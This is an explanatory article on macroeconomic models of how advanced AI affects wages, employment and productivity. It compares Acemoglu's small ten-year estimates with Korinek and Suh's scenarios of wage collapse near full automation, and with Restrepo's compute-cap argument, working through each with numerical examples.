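# Economists' macroeconomic models of employment and wages under advanced AI

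## How automating tasks changes wages

Macroeconomic models of advanced AI are sets of equations that economists use to work out how output, wages and jobs change as machines take over work that people now do. Two of the most prominent models give very different results. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025, first circulated in 2024), Daron Acemoglu finds small gains over ten years. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Korinek and Suh find that wages collapse once AI reaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), which in these models means AI that can perform every task humans can.

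Both answers come out of the same basic model, so it makes sense to start there.

### The task model

In a task model, firms produce output by combining many tasks, each done by workers or machines. *Automation* (Restrepo 2023), a review of this literature, gives the example of making a car, which requires designing it and procuring, assembling and welding the parts. Automation allows capital to do a task that only workers could do before. Capital is anything people can produce and accumulate for use in production, including machines, buildings, software and computing power.

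Within an automated task, capital and labour are perfect substitutes. A welding robot does the same job as a human welder, and the firm picks whichever costs less. Restrepo admits that this is a strong assumption, since some customers prefer to deal with a person and some machines need a person to tend them, but he thinks it fits narrowly defined tasks well.

The elasticity of substitution between tasks measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When it is below 1, a task that grows more slowly than the others limits output. For example, a carmaker that does ten times as much welding but no extra design work does not produce ten times as many cars. Korinek and Suh assume an elasticity below 1. Under that assumption, machines that replace workers in one task can make workers in the other tasks more valuable.

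Nakamura and Zeira (2018), in *Automation and Unemployment*, credit the first task model to David Champernowne in 1961. Zeira (1998), in *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth*, then built a growth model with tasks, in which inventions save labour but require more capital. Firms adopt these inventions only where wages are high enough to make the machines worth buying, which Zeira used to explain why rich countries mechanise while poor ones often do not.

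Zeira's model has two implications that do not fit the historical record, both of which Nakamura and Zeira point out. The labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers, shrinks towards zero as automation proceeds. And total factor productivity (TFP), the output that an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital, never grows. In 2018, Acemoglu and Restrepo addressed these problems by adding new tasks, meaning work that did not exist before and in which people have an advantage over machines. If new tasks arrive fast enough, automation can continue for a very long time without pushing workers out of production.

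Korinek and Suh deliberately leave out new tasks. They break work down into "atomistic" tasks, far smaller than anything in a job description, and argue that a new occupation only recombines existing ones. In prompt engineering, for example, a person decides what output to aim for, writes a prompt, reads and evaluates the result, and tries again, all things people could do long before chatbots existed. Korinek and Suh rank atomistic tasks by how much computing power a machine needs to perform them, and in their model the tasks that need the least are automated first. If new occupations do only recombine existing tasks, an AI that can perform all of those tasks will also be able to do whatever jobs people invent next. But if people have an advantage in whole jobs that they don't have in the separate tasks, the model leaves out the main thing that has protected wages in the past.

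### A worked example

Korinek and Suh's simplest case has one unit of capital, one unit of labour, an elasticity of 0.5 and a technology level of 1. In any automated task, a unit of capital gets as much done as a unit of labour. If capital can do a share P of tasks, firms spread their capital evenly over those tasks, putting 1/P units on each, and spread their workers evenly over the rest, putting 1/(1−P) on each.

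At an elasticity of 0.5, output is the harmonic mean of the quantities of all the tasks, a kind of average that the scarcest items dominate. That gives

Y = 1 / (P² + (1−P)²)

for output. In a competitive market the wage equals what one more unit of labour would add to output, which comes to Y²(1−P)². The return to capital, by the same reasoning, is Y²P².

| Share of tasks automated (P) | Output | Wage | Return to capital | Labour share |
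|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 100% |
| 0.2 | 1.47 | 1.38 | 0.09 | 94% |
| 0.3 | 1.72 | 1.46 | 0.27 | 84% |
| 0.4 | 1.92 | 1.33 | 0.59 | 69% |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 50% |

Output rises with each row of the table. The wage rises by almost half, peaks when machines can do about 29% of tasks, and then falls back to its starting level.

The two factors in the wage formula correspond to two effects that recur throughout this literature. The productivity effect, here Y², raises wages because automation makes the economy more productive. The displacement effect, here (1−P)², lowers wages because workers crowd into the remaining tasks. As P rises from 0 to 0.3, the productivity factor nearly triples, from 1 to 2.97, while the displacement factor roughly halves, from 1 to 0.49, so wages rise. As P rises from 0.3 to 0.5, the productivity factor grows by only another 35% and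 the displacement factor roughly halves again, so wages fall.

The productivity effect runs out because automation spreads capital over more tasks until each automated task has no more capital than each remaining task has labour. At P = 0.2, each automated task has five units of capital, while each remaining task has only 1.25 units of labour. Automating one more task raises output sharply because it uses plentiful capital and frees scarce workers for the other tasks. By P = 0.5, every task has exactly two units of either capital or labour, so automating one more does not raise output.

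Past that point, labour is no longer scarcer than capital. If all workers stayed in the tasks that only they can do, each of those tasks would have more workers than each automated task has machines, and an extra worker would add less there than in an automated task. Some workers therefore move to automated tasks and do the same work as the machines. An extra worker is then worth as much to a firm as an extra unit of capital, so the two earn the same return. In this example both earn 1, and output stays at 2 however many more tasks machines become able to do.

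With other amounts of capital K and labour L, the threshold at which labour loses its scarcity is P = K/(K+L). Korinek and Suh stress that this threshold does not depend on the elasticity of substitution, so strong bottlenecks between tasks make wages climb higher without moving it. More capital raises the threshold. In a second example, with ten units of capital to one of labour and an elasticity of 0.2, it is 10/11, or about 91% of tasks. Wages in that example climb steeply until machines can do roughly four fifths of all tasks, then fall by about 85% before the threshold is reached. In this model, a long stretch of rising wages is therefore weak evidence that further automation will also raise them.

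### Why the supply of capital matters

The fall in wages depends on the table's assumption that the capital stock stays at 1. All income in the model is either wages or returns to capital. Between P = 0.3 and P = 0.5, output grows by 0.28, but the return to capital grows by 0.73. Owners of capital receive the whole gain and another 0.46 that used to go to workers.

A return that almost quadruples would normally lead people to build more machines. Suppose they keep building until the return falls back to 0.27, its level at P = 0.3. With the same technology as in the table, Korinek and Suh's equations then give a wage of 1.75 instead of 1.33 at P = 0.4, and 2.20 instead of 1.00 at P = 0.5. The capital stock would have to grow to 1.7 units in the first case and almost 2.9 in the second.

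Caselli and Manning (2017), in *Robot Arithmetic*, prove a more general version. They assume an economy with one good, competitive markets and constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling every input doubles output. Leaving aside materials that production uses up, total wages equal output minus the cost of capital, which is the interest rate plus depreciation on each unit. When technology improves, the existing inputs produce more. Firms may also install more capital, but each added unit costs exactly what it adds to output, so the amount left for wages doesn't change. As long as the interest rate stays the same, the entire direct gain therefore goes to workers. Restrepo states the same result in terms of productivity. If capital is in fully elastic supply, the gains and losses of different groups of workers, weighted by their shares of income, add up to the gain in TFP. He traces the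 idea to Herbert Simon in 1965.

The proof is short and hard to fault, so any dispute has to be about its assumptions. Caselli and Manning discuss several. If the new technology pushes up interest rates, owners of capital earn the higher rate on the whole capital stock, and wages can fall. If robots need a rare mineral in fixed supply, the benefits may go to the mineral's owners. With more than one good, average wages are certain to rise only if investment goods do not become more expensive relative to consumer goods, and most data show them becoming cheaper. Caselli and Manning also compare one steady state of the economy with another and do not model the transition, which a worker facing rapid automation would care about most.

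The table shows how automation affects wages before the capital stock has had time to grow, and the constant-return case shows the effect once it has fully adjusted. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) describes real transitions as a race between automation, which lowers wages, and capital accumulation, which raises them. Accumulation stops raising wages at full automation, when capital can do every task. A worker's labor is then worth only as much as the capital that could do the same job, however much capital there is.

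### Wages, the labour share and employment

Falling wages, a falling labour share and job losses are separate predictions, though people often treat them as one. In the table, the labour share falls in every row, including those where the wage rises, so a falling labour share does not show that workers are getting poorer. With the extra capital, the wage has risen to 2.20 at P = 0.5, but the labour share has fallen from 84% to 74% because output has grown faster than the wage.

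The wage is also different from income. Korinek and Suh's economy has a single representative household that owns all the labour and capital, so its income doubles between the first row and the last even though its wage is the same in both. Someone who owned no capital would be no better off than before automation began.

The workers in the example are all alike, so they all earn the same wage. In Restrepo's version, workers have different skills, and automation can cut the pay of those it displaces while average pay rises. This happens only if the displaced workers cannot easily move into other work and the machines save firms little money. Acemoglu and Restrepo call machines that save so little "so-so" technologies. Caselli and Manning accept that most workers could lose in this way, and propose taxing the winners as a remedy.

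Both 2024 models assume that everyone who wants work finds it. In Korinek and Suh's equations, the wage adjusts until firms hire the whole labour force. Every row of the table, including the last, has full employment. The wage collapse they describe means that work pays very little, and citing it as a forecast of mass unemployment would be a mistake.

Restrepo reports an estimate that taking a US industry from no robots to ten per thousand workers raised its value added by 12.5%, cut its employment by 6.25% and lowered its labour share by five percentage points. Industry comparisons cannot show the effect on total employment, because they do not track whether the workers who left found jobs elsewhere, or at what pay.

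del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), in *AI and jobs*, count this as a gap in most of the theory. Economists typically compare the economy before a shock with the economy after it has fully adjusted, whereas displaced workers go through spells of unemployment, have the wrong skills for the vacancies on offer, and meet wages that do not bend quickly. Where pay cannot fall, displacement that would have shown up as lower wages can show up as lost jobs.

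The task model also allows for unemployment. In Nakamura and Zeira's version, workers spend one period searching whenever a machine takes over their task, and the resulting unemployment fades to zero over time. This result depends on the assumption that the labour share never shrinks to zero, which requires new work to appear faster than machines take over the old. That assumption was reasonable for the twentieth century, but it excludes the case that worries Korinek and Suh. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, also drop the full-employment assumption and have displaced workers search for jobs in other occupations.

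## Acemoglu's estimate of small gains over ten years

In the worked example, machines took over as much as half of all tasks. Acemoglu considers a much smaller change, in which AI affects a few per cent of US tasks over about ten years. For a change that small, he can estimate the gain in TFP from two numbers without solving the whole model.

### Hulten's theorem

The shortcut is a version of Hulten's theorem, a result about how savings in one part of an economy add up to gains for the whole:

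TFP gain ≈ share of GDP in affected tasks × average cost saving in those tasks

If a task accounts for 2% of GDP and its cost falls by 10%, the economy can produce the same output with 0.2% fewer resources. The calculation is the same whether a machine replaces the worker or helps the worker finish sooner. Acemoglu calls the second case task complementarity, and his estimate covers both.

The formula leaves out how firms rearrange production after the cost falls. In a competitive economy, firms have already divided labour and capital among tasks so that moving a little from one task to another gains nothing. After a small fall in cost, rearranging therefore adds almost nothing to the direct saving.

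After a large fall in costs, firms' shift towards the cheaper tasks adds a lot to the saving, and how much depends on the elasticity of substitution. Suppose the cost of tasks worth half of GDP fell by 90%. The formula gives a saving of 45% of total costs. In a task model with unchanged wages and capital costs, the saving is 57% at an elasticity of 0.5 and 82% at an elasticity of 2. Wages and capital costs would in fact change too, as they did in the worked example.

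None of this matters much for Acemoglu's estimate because his numbers are small. With an elasticity of 0.5, the exact calculation raises his main result from 0.66% to 0.69%. If his estimate is badly wrong, the error comes from his inputs or from what he leaves out.

### Where the 0.66% comes from

The first input is the share of work that AI could affect. In *GPTs are GPTs* (2024), Eloundou and colleagues rated the tasks in O*NET, a database of US occupations, by how much large language models and related software could help with them. Acemoglu averaged their most detailed index within each occupation, weighted the occupations by their share of total US wages, and calculated that 20% of labour tasks are exposed to AI. The index does not distinguish between replacing workers and assisting them, and it includes no dates or cost savings.

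Firms will use AI in an exposed task only if doing so is profitable. To estimate how often it would be, Acemoglu used a study by Svanberg and colleagues (2024), who compared costs and benefits for computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. They found that AI would be profitable in 23% of exposed tasks. Multiplying the 20% of tasks that are exposed by 23% gives 4.6% of all tasks affected within ten years.

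Acemoglu based the cost saving on two studies of people using generative AI. Noy and Zhang (2023) found a gain of 40% in professional writing, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2023) found 14% among customer service workers. The average, 27%, is a saving on labour only, so Acemoglu multiplied it by the labour share in the affected industries, 0.535, to get a saving of 14.4% on total costs.

The TFP gain is then 0.046 × 0.144, or 0.66% over the decade, which is less than 0.07% a year. Acemoglu left out a third study, in which Peng and colleagues (2023) found a 56% gain for programmers, because he doubted it would apply widely. Including it, or allowing for cheaper chips, raises the result to around 0.9%.

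The 23% figure is the weakest of these inputs. It describes a different technology from the language models on which the other numbers are based, and Svanberg and colleagues calculated it using the computing costs of the time.

### Easy and hard tasks

Acemoglu thinks even 0.66% is probably too high, because the studies behind the 27% looked at tasks that are easy for AI to learn. In an easy-to-learn task, the right action depends little on context and anyone can check whether it worked. Economic Policy's *Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of an earlier draft, gives boiling an egg and writing a computer subroutine as examples. In a hard-to-learn task, such as finding the cause of a persistent cough, the right action depends heavily on context and there is no objective measure of success to learn from. AI then has to learn mostly from how people behave in similar situations.

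Acemoglu estimates that at most 73% of exposed tasks are easy, and assumes that the gains in hard tasks are a quarter as large. The average gain falls to about 80% of its earlier level (0.73 + 0.27 × 0.25), which lowers the TFP estimate to 0.53%. He describes these assumptions as speculative. (The earlier draft had 0.71% and 0.55%, and press reports still repeat the second figure.)

The cough is now a less convincing example. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) described a study in *Science* in which the company's system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, against 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80% and 47%. A system that had only learned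 to imitate average physicians would not beat them by such margins. But these cases all have a known answer, which is often missing when a real patient's cough clears up on its own.

Higher accuracy also does not necessarily lower costs. The saving depends on how much of a physician's time the system frees, which tests it orders, and whether someone still has to check its conclusions. The main benefit may be better health, which could be worth a great deal to patients without making a consultation cheaper.

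Even if the study did show that hard tasks bring the same savings as easy ones, Acemoglu's estimate would only go back up to 0.66%. Reliable AI diagnosis would have a larger effect if it added to the 4.6% of tasks that he expects AI to affect. In an article for Fortune (2024), he accepted that physicians could benefit from AI in diagnosis and treatment, but said that this required "much more reliable AI models".

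### Small effects on wages

GDP grows by more than TFP because firms invest in response to higher productivity. If the capital stock grows in proportion to TFP, Acemoglu finds that GDP rises by 0.93% to 1.16% over the decade, or by no more than 0.90% once he allows for hard tasks. If firms invest as heavily as they did in earlier waves of automation, GDP rises by 1.56%, or 1.4% with hard tasks. The extra GDP from investment overstates the benefit to households, who consume less while firms build the capital. Even a 1.56% increase adds only about 0.15 percentage points a year to growth, which fits the modest scenario of Korinek and colleagues, where AI adds less than half a point to GDP growth by 2030.

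To estimate wages, Acemoglu assumes that machines replace workers in every exposed task. The average wage still rises by 1.0%, or by 0.8% when he accounts for hard tasks, because the productivity effect slightly outweighs the displacement effect. Wages grow more slowly than output, so capital's share of income rises by about 0.3 percentage points.

Acemoglu estimates that AI will change inequality between groups of workers only a little. Robots and earlier software harmed some groups much more than others, but the tasks exposed to AI are spread more evenly. However, he finds that some women with little education lose real earnings, especially white women born in the United States.

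AI can also assist workers instead of automating their tasks, as it did in several of the early studies, where less skilled workers gained the most. Acemoglu argues that their pay need not rise as much as their productivity. In the row of the worked example where machines do 40% of tasks, making workers 10% more productive in all their remaining tasks raises output by 6.7% and the return to capital by 14%, but raises the wage by only 3.5%. Workers get more done, but the amount of capital in the other tasks is fixed, so each unit of their work is worth less. If firms then build more capital, workers keep more of the gain, as Caselli and Manning's result implies.

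Higher productivity can lower a group's pay. Suppose one group of workers does all of a small task, and AI lets them do 10% more of it. At an elasticity of 0.5, the price of that task has to fall by about 17% before the rest of the economy will use the extra amount, so the group as a whole earns 9% less. Some of its members can switch to other tasks, which limits the loss but also pushes down wages in the work they move into. Acemoglu makes the same general point with an example in which raising the productivity of low-skill workers in certain tasks increases inequality.

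New tasks would do more for wages, because workers would no longer crowd into a shrinking set of tasks. Acemoglu expects larger gains in pay and productivity to depend on them, but he leaves them out of his main estimate and argues that AI research is not currently aimed at creating them. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*, reports that Acemoglu still sees new tasks as "the real pathway to true human complementarity". Korinek and Suh, as explained above, doubt that such tasks are new in any sense that would protect workers.

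Some new tasks could also make people worse off. Acemoglu mentions deepfakes, manipulative advertising and AI-powered cyberattacks, all of which can add to measured GDP. He bases a rough calculation on a study of social media by Bursztyn and colleagues (2023), who found that people would pay to use Instagram or TikTok as long as others do, but would prefer that nobody used them. In that calculation, AI appears to raise GDP by 2% while lowering welfare by the equivalent of 0.72% of consumption. The numbers are very speculative, as he acknowledges, but they show that a larger GDP effect would not always make people better off.

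### The same formula with other inputs

If AI affected all the exposed tasks instead of 23% of them, Acemoglu's formula would give a TFP gain of about 2.9% over ten years. That is more than four times his estimate, but still under 0.3% a year. A much larger gain would also require a larger exposed share or a larger cost saving.

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, use the same formula as Acemoglu but reach a very different conclusion, as the MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* explains. They change three of the four inputs and keep the labour share of 0.57 from Acemoglu's earlier draft.

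| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks exposed to AI | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Exposed tasks where AI is profitable | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Labour cost saving | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour share | 0.535 | 0.57 | 1.1 |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | 10.3 |

The tenfold gap comes from multiplying several moderate disagreements. For the same reason, Aghion and Bunel's own range is wide, from 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points of TFP growth a year around a central estimate of 0.68.

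Their best argument is that using 23% as the profitable share in a ten-year forecast assumes AI will not get any cheaper. Svanberg and colleagues also modelled falling costs. If costs fall by 22% a year, a rate Aghion and Bunel take from a study of computing prices, AI becomes profitable in about half of exposed tasks within ten years. At 50% a year, the share reaches about 80%. With Acemoglu's other inputs unchanged, those shares would give TFP gains of 1.4% and 2.3%.

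The higher exposure figure has weaker support. It comes from Pizzinelli and colleagues (2023), who measured exposure through the abilities that work requires instead of rating each task. Their figure is not a share of GDP, but Aghion and Bunel assume that the GDP share would be similar. They then apply a 40% labour saving to this much broader set of work. The 40% comes from three studies of programming, writing and customer service, where AI was known to help, and there is little reason to expect the same savings across three fifths of the economy.

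Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2024) of the OECD also adapted Acemoglu's method. In *Miracle or Myth?*, they replace his share of exposed tasks that are profitable to automate with the share of firms that adopt AI, and estimate that AI will add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to US TFP growth. A follow-up, *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2025), projects that 30% to 60% of firms in the United States, Canada, Britain and Germany will use AI in core business functions by 2034. The low end assumes that AI spreads as fast as electricity did, and the high end as fast as mobile phones did.

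They also treat the cost saving differently. They start from a gain of 30%, close to Acemoglu's 27%, but do not multiply it by the labour share. They reason that a worker who finishes sooner also frees up the computer and the office, so the saving applies to capital too. That choice alone doubles the result. It makes sense if firms can put the freed equipment and space to other uses, but a firm that keeps the same office for the same staff saves only on labour.

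With these inputs, Filippucci and colleagues find that AI adds 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in the United States and Britain, and 0.2 to 0.8 points in Italy and Japan, which have smaller finance, technology and professional service sectors. Labour productivity, or output per worker or per hour, also rises when workers get more capital, so these figures are not directly comparable with estimates of TFP growth. Acemoglu's closest equivalent figure is about 0.1 points a year.

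The OECD models also let sectors change size, which the simple formula does not. If AI makes legal and financial services much cheaper but people do not want many more of them, spending shifts towards sectors such as construction, where AI helps less, and average growth slows. Economists call this the Baumol effect. In *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026) allow for this effect across 65 US industries and still find that AI could add up to 0.9 percentage points a year to TFP growth.

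More recent data come from the use of AI itself. Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) had the company's model, Claude, estimate how long the tasks in 100,000 conversations would have taken without help. The average was about 90 minutes, and Claude cut the time by about 80%, roughly three times the saving that Acemoglu assumed. Scaled up to the whole economy, this came to 1.8 points a year of labour productivity growth. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Says AI Could Nearly Double US Productivity Growth*, the company converted its results into TFP growth of 1.1% a year by weighting jobs by their share of total pay and assuming that workers receive 64% of national income.

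That estimate has weaknesses. Anthropic sells Claude, Claude estimated its own time savings, and people bring it the tasks they expect it to handle well. The Decoder reported that Anthropic later roughly halved the 1.8 points to account for failures. On tasks sent through the interface that businesses use to build Claude into their own software, it succeeded at about 60% of those that would take a person under an hour and about 45% of those that would take over five hours. Failures reduce the cost saving because someone has to notice them and redo the work. Even the halved estimate is many times Acemoglu's figure.

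### Scientific discovery and Acemoglu's view in 2026

All these estimates concern the production of existing goods and services. Acemoglu leaves out the possibility that AI will transform science because he thinks large advances of that kind are unlikely within ten years. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, call AI's effect on innovation a crucial open question. A technology that speeds up invention can raise productivity growth for longer than an invention like the light bulb, which raises it only while it spreads.

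AI has already made an advance of that size in mathematics. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He released the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). This makes Acemoglu's exclusion harder to defend as a judgement about what AI can do. But a proof needs no laboratory or factory, while a new material, as Aghion and Bunel point out, must pass experimental tests before anyone can use it.

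Acemoglu's estimates have changed little. In June 2026 he told Lichtenberg that firms would profitably automate only about 5% of tasks in the near term, adding 1% to 1.5% to GDP. The following month, in an essay that appeared in Chinese on 虎嗅网 as *阿西莫格鲁：AI不会迅速取代多数工作，应以员工为中心而非全面自动化* (2026), he estimated that AI could fully replace less than 5% of work within ten years. He also argued that AI's impressive results in coding and radiology came from laboratory settings with clearly defined tasks, and that productivity statistics did not yet show any gains.

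The exposure ratings behind the original 5% figure describe the language models of 2023, and the cost savings come from tools of the same period, though slow adoption could justify keeping the figure even as the models improve. In *A new look at the economics of AI*, Walsh quotes Acemoglu's view that his estimate would change considerably only if AI affected a larger fraction of tasks or made new discoveries. Acemoglu also told Lichtenberg that huge productivity gains from automation would require "something close to AGI". His disagreement with Korinek and Suh is therefore largely about how many tasks machines will be able to do, and how soon.

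## Wages as automation nears completion

Acemoglu's forecast covers about 5% of tasks. Korinek and Suh start from an economy in which machines already do most tasks, and follow it until machines can do all of them.

### The race between automation and capital

Korinek and Suh measure a task's complexity by the computing power a machine needs for it. In their basic model, the frontier between the tasks machines can do and more complex ones advances at a fixed exponential rate that no one can change. This is in line with Moore's law, the observation that the performance of computer chips doubles about every two years. The number of tasks machines take over each year depends on how many lie just beyond the frontier. Whether wages then rise or fall depends on whether capital accumulates fast enough to keep pace with automation.

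In Korinek and Suh's simulations, machines can do 61% of tasks at the start, and there are 4.6 units of capital per worker. They chose these figures so that workers would receive 66% of income. Korinek and Suh do not state the starting wage, but their parameters imply one of about 1.40. At full automation the wage is 0.5, the same as the return on a unit of capital and about 64% below the starting wage.

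The same parameters give a lower and an upper limit for the wage at each stage. The wage is at its lower limit if the capital stock never grows. It is at its upper limit if the capital stock grows instantly until its return falls to 14%, which just covers 10% for depreciation and the 4% that households require to postpone consumption.

| Share of tasks machines can do | Wage if capital never grows | Wage if capital adjusts at once | Capital needed for the higher wage |
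|---|---|---|---|
| 61% | 1.40 | 1.50 | 5.1 |
| 80% | 0.62 | 4.16 | 22 |
| 90% | 0.50 | 13.7 | 89 |
| 99% | 0.50 | 1,134 | 8,900 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.50 | – |

If capital stays at 4.6 units per worker, wages peak when machines can do 58% of tasks, so the further automation considered here lowers wages from the start. If enough capital is added, wages keep rising until machines can do the last task, then fall to 0.5.

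The enormous wages near full automation are only a theoretical limit. The economy would need more than 1,900 times its starting capital to reach them at 99% automation. In both simulations that end in AGI, capital falls so far behind automation that wages collapse before machines can do everything.

### How fast is too fast

Machines will eventually be able to do every task only if human work has a maximum complexity. Korinek and Suh think it may, because the brain has finite computing capacity. If so, the automation frontier passes the hardest human task in finite time, and the wage falls to 0.5 regardless of how much people have saved.

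If there is no maximum, some tasks always remain, and what happens to wages depends on the pace of automation. Korinek and Suh write in the abstract of the National Bureau of Economic Research version that wages may rise forever if automation "proceeds sufficiently slowly".

Suppose that machines take over a constant share of the remaining tasks each year. At 1% a year, wages grow by 2% a year, roughly what rich countries have experienced over the past century. Wages grow fastest at a pace of 9%, when they rise by 18% a year. Beyond that, faster automation hurts: at a pace of 15%, wage growth is down to 6%, and above 18% automation outruns capital and wages fall to 0.5 for good. (Between 9% and 18%, wages grow more slowly than output, so the labour share must tend to zero. Korinek and Suh write that it tends to one, which looks like a slip.)

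The 18% threshold depends heavily on saving. It is the rate at which capital can grow once machines do almost everything, and in this calibration households must save 56% of output to reach it. If they saved 25%, capital could grow by only 2.5% a year under the same equations, and any faster pace of automation would lower wages to 0.5.

*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) also models technology that makes people more productive in the tasks they keep. If that technology improves or capital accumulates fast enough, labour income can persist even as people's share of tasks shrinks towards zero.

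### Four simulations

Korinek and Suh's first simulation is a business-as-usual scenario in which machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year. Output grows by about 2% a year, and wages grow almost as fast.

In the next two scenarios, AGI arrives after 20 years and after 5 years, the ends of a range that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton gave in May 2023. In the 20-year scenario, wages rise slightly and then collapse before AGI arrives. In the 5-year scenario, they collapse after about three years. Output growth, meanwhile, speeds up and eventually settles at 18% a year.

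The three years follow fairly directly from the starting capital. With 4.6 units of capital per worker, labour stops being scarce when machines can do 82% of tasks. If machines take over the remaining tasks evenly over five years, they reach 82% after 2.7 years, and new capital delays the collapse in wages a little.

In the fourth simulation, a burst of automation leaves a long tail of tasks to people, perhaps for legal or cultural reasons. Wages collapse to 0.5, much as in the 5-year case. But capital keeps accumulating, and around year nine it becomes plentiful enough to make labour scarce again, so wages recover and keep growing. During the first few years, workers could not tell from their pay alone whether the fall was permanent.

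The arrival dates in these simulations are assumptions. The simulations show how wages would respond to a given automation schedule, but they are not evidence that AI will follow it.

New occupations would not stop wages from falling in this model, because they only recombine elementary tasks that machines can already do. If scarce natural resources receive 10% of income, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual, because the scarcity slows capital accumulation. Reserving some jobs for people, such as those of priests and judges, can keep wages growing, but the economy eventually forgoes almost all of its potential output.

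At full automation, the wage equals the model's technology level, which the simulations hold constant at 0.5. If AI automated research and made discoveries that raised this level, wages would rise with it, but the level would have to almost triple for wages to return to 1.40.

### The compute cap on wages

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches the much more hopeful-sounding conclusion that workers as a group earn at least as much after AGI as before it. He assumes that AI can do any kind of work with enough computing power (compute), though some kinds need more than others. He also assumes that compute is limited at any given time but grows without bound.

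Suppose the compute needed to replace an hour of a nurse's work could produce $30 of output elsewhere. A hospital will not pay a nurse more than $30 an hour, because above that it would do better to use the compute. The wage does not fall to zero either, because the nurse's work frees compute for other uses. As the stock of compute grows, so does the economy, but in the long run the $30 figure does not change.

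Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing energy, from supplementary work, such as hospitality or the arts. The economy cannot keep growing without more and more bottleneck work, and AI eventually does most of it. Some supplementary work may stay with people indefinitely, but their pay remains below the cost of replacing them, which is why nobody automates the work.

In *Discussion*, their response to Restrepo, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt that compute can replace every kind of work. Spectators, for example, care about athletes partly because they are human. Restrepo argues that enough compute can make up for a missing human touch, and asks whether anyone would keep a sick child from a superhuman medical system because it lacked that touch. His argument is more convincing for medicine, where patients mainly want to get better, than for sport, where people pay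 to see human effort.

Because wages level off while output keeps growing, labour's share of income tends to zero. Restrepo cites estimates of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ operations a second for a human brain and up to 10⁵⁴ for all the computers that might one day exist. The fall in labour's share could still take a long time. His figure for existing computers is about 10²¹, while eight billion brains come to at least 8 × 10²⁴. If replacing a person takes as much computation as a brain performs, computing capacity would have to reach several thousand times its current level before it accounted for half of all income.

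### Why both results can be true

Restrepo proves his claim about total wages with a thought experiment. He imagines 1% of the workforce, with the same mix of skills as the whole, producing things the way everyone did before AGI. With constant returns to scale, this group would make 1% of what the old economy made. If the old economy made 100, all of which went to wages, the group would make 1.

When these workers move, the rest of the economy loses the output they were adding, which in a competitive market equals their wages. If total wages had fallen to 80, the loss would be only 0.8, and moving them would raise total output by 0.2. But production in a competitive economy is already efficient, so no such move can raise output. Total wages must therefore be at least 100.

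The proof requires labour and compute to be the only scarce resources. If the group also needed land or energy, it would have to compete with AI for them. Restrepo expects AGI to help expand the supply of both. Even if it did not, he argues, the combined income from wages and such resources would still rise, though that would not help a worker who owns no land.

The result also applies only to total wages. A translator could lose most of her pay while the total rises.

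The third condition is that the economy before AGI has no compute, so people do all the work. Thompson and colleagues point out that it is unclear whether workers would also gain if the transition started from today's partial automation.

Korinek and Suh's numbers show why the starting point matters. To keep producing as at the start of their simulations, a group would need 4.6 units of capital per worker, and each worker would produce 2.14. After full automation, each unit of capital costs 0.5 to rent, up from 0.16, so the rent would be 2.3 per worker, more than each worker produces. Without capital, each worker would produce 0.5, exactly what they could earn elsewhere.

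In Korinek and Suh's model, the wage is 0.5 when machines can do nothing. It rises to 1.40 only because machines do some of the work while people are still essential for the rest, and it collapses back to 0.5 when machines can do everything. The final wage is no lower than it would be without automation, as Restrepo's result implies.

In Restrepo's model, workers can end up better off than they would be without automation, because they specialise in the work that takes the most compute to replace. Workers cannot gain this way in Korinek and Suh's model, because a unit of capital replaces them equally well in every task.

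Wages on the path to AGI also depend on whether compute or algorithms limit automation. In Restrepo's model, if AI can do a job before there is enough compute to make using it worthwhile, firms automate gradually and total wages rise throughout, although some groups lose ground for a while. If compute is plentiful and algorithms are the limit, workers whom AI cannot yet replace earn a premium, which they lose as soon as AI can do the last of their tasks. The wage collapse in Korinek and Suh's model is an example of this second case. Thompson and colleagues expect a mixture, with compute limiting the automation of some tasks and missing abilities limiting that of others.

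### When automation depends on workers' data

Both models take the growth of AI's abilities as given. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) makes it depend on the work done in the economy. Performing a task creates data, such as call transcripts, legal files or videos of surgery, and this data makes machines better at the task, with diminishing returns. Workers therefore help train the machines that replace them, since firms switch to machines once they are cheaper than workers.

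If tasks are hard to substitute for one another, as Korinek and Suh assume, machines eventually do almost all of them. But with a fixed capital stock this happens slowly, because people's share of tasks shrinks as a power of time. For example, if the share were proportional to 1/t and stood at 10% in year 10, it would reach 1% in year 100 and 0.1% in year 1,000.

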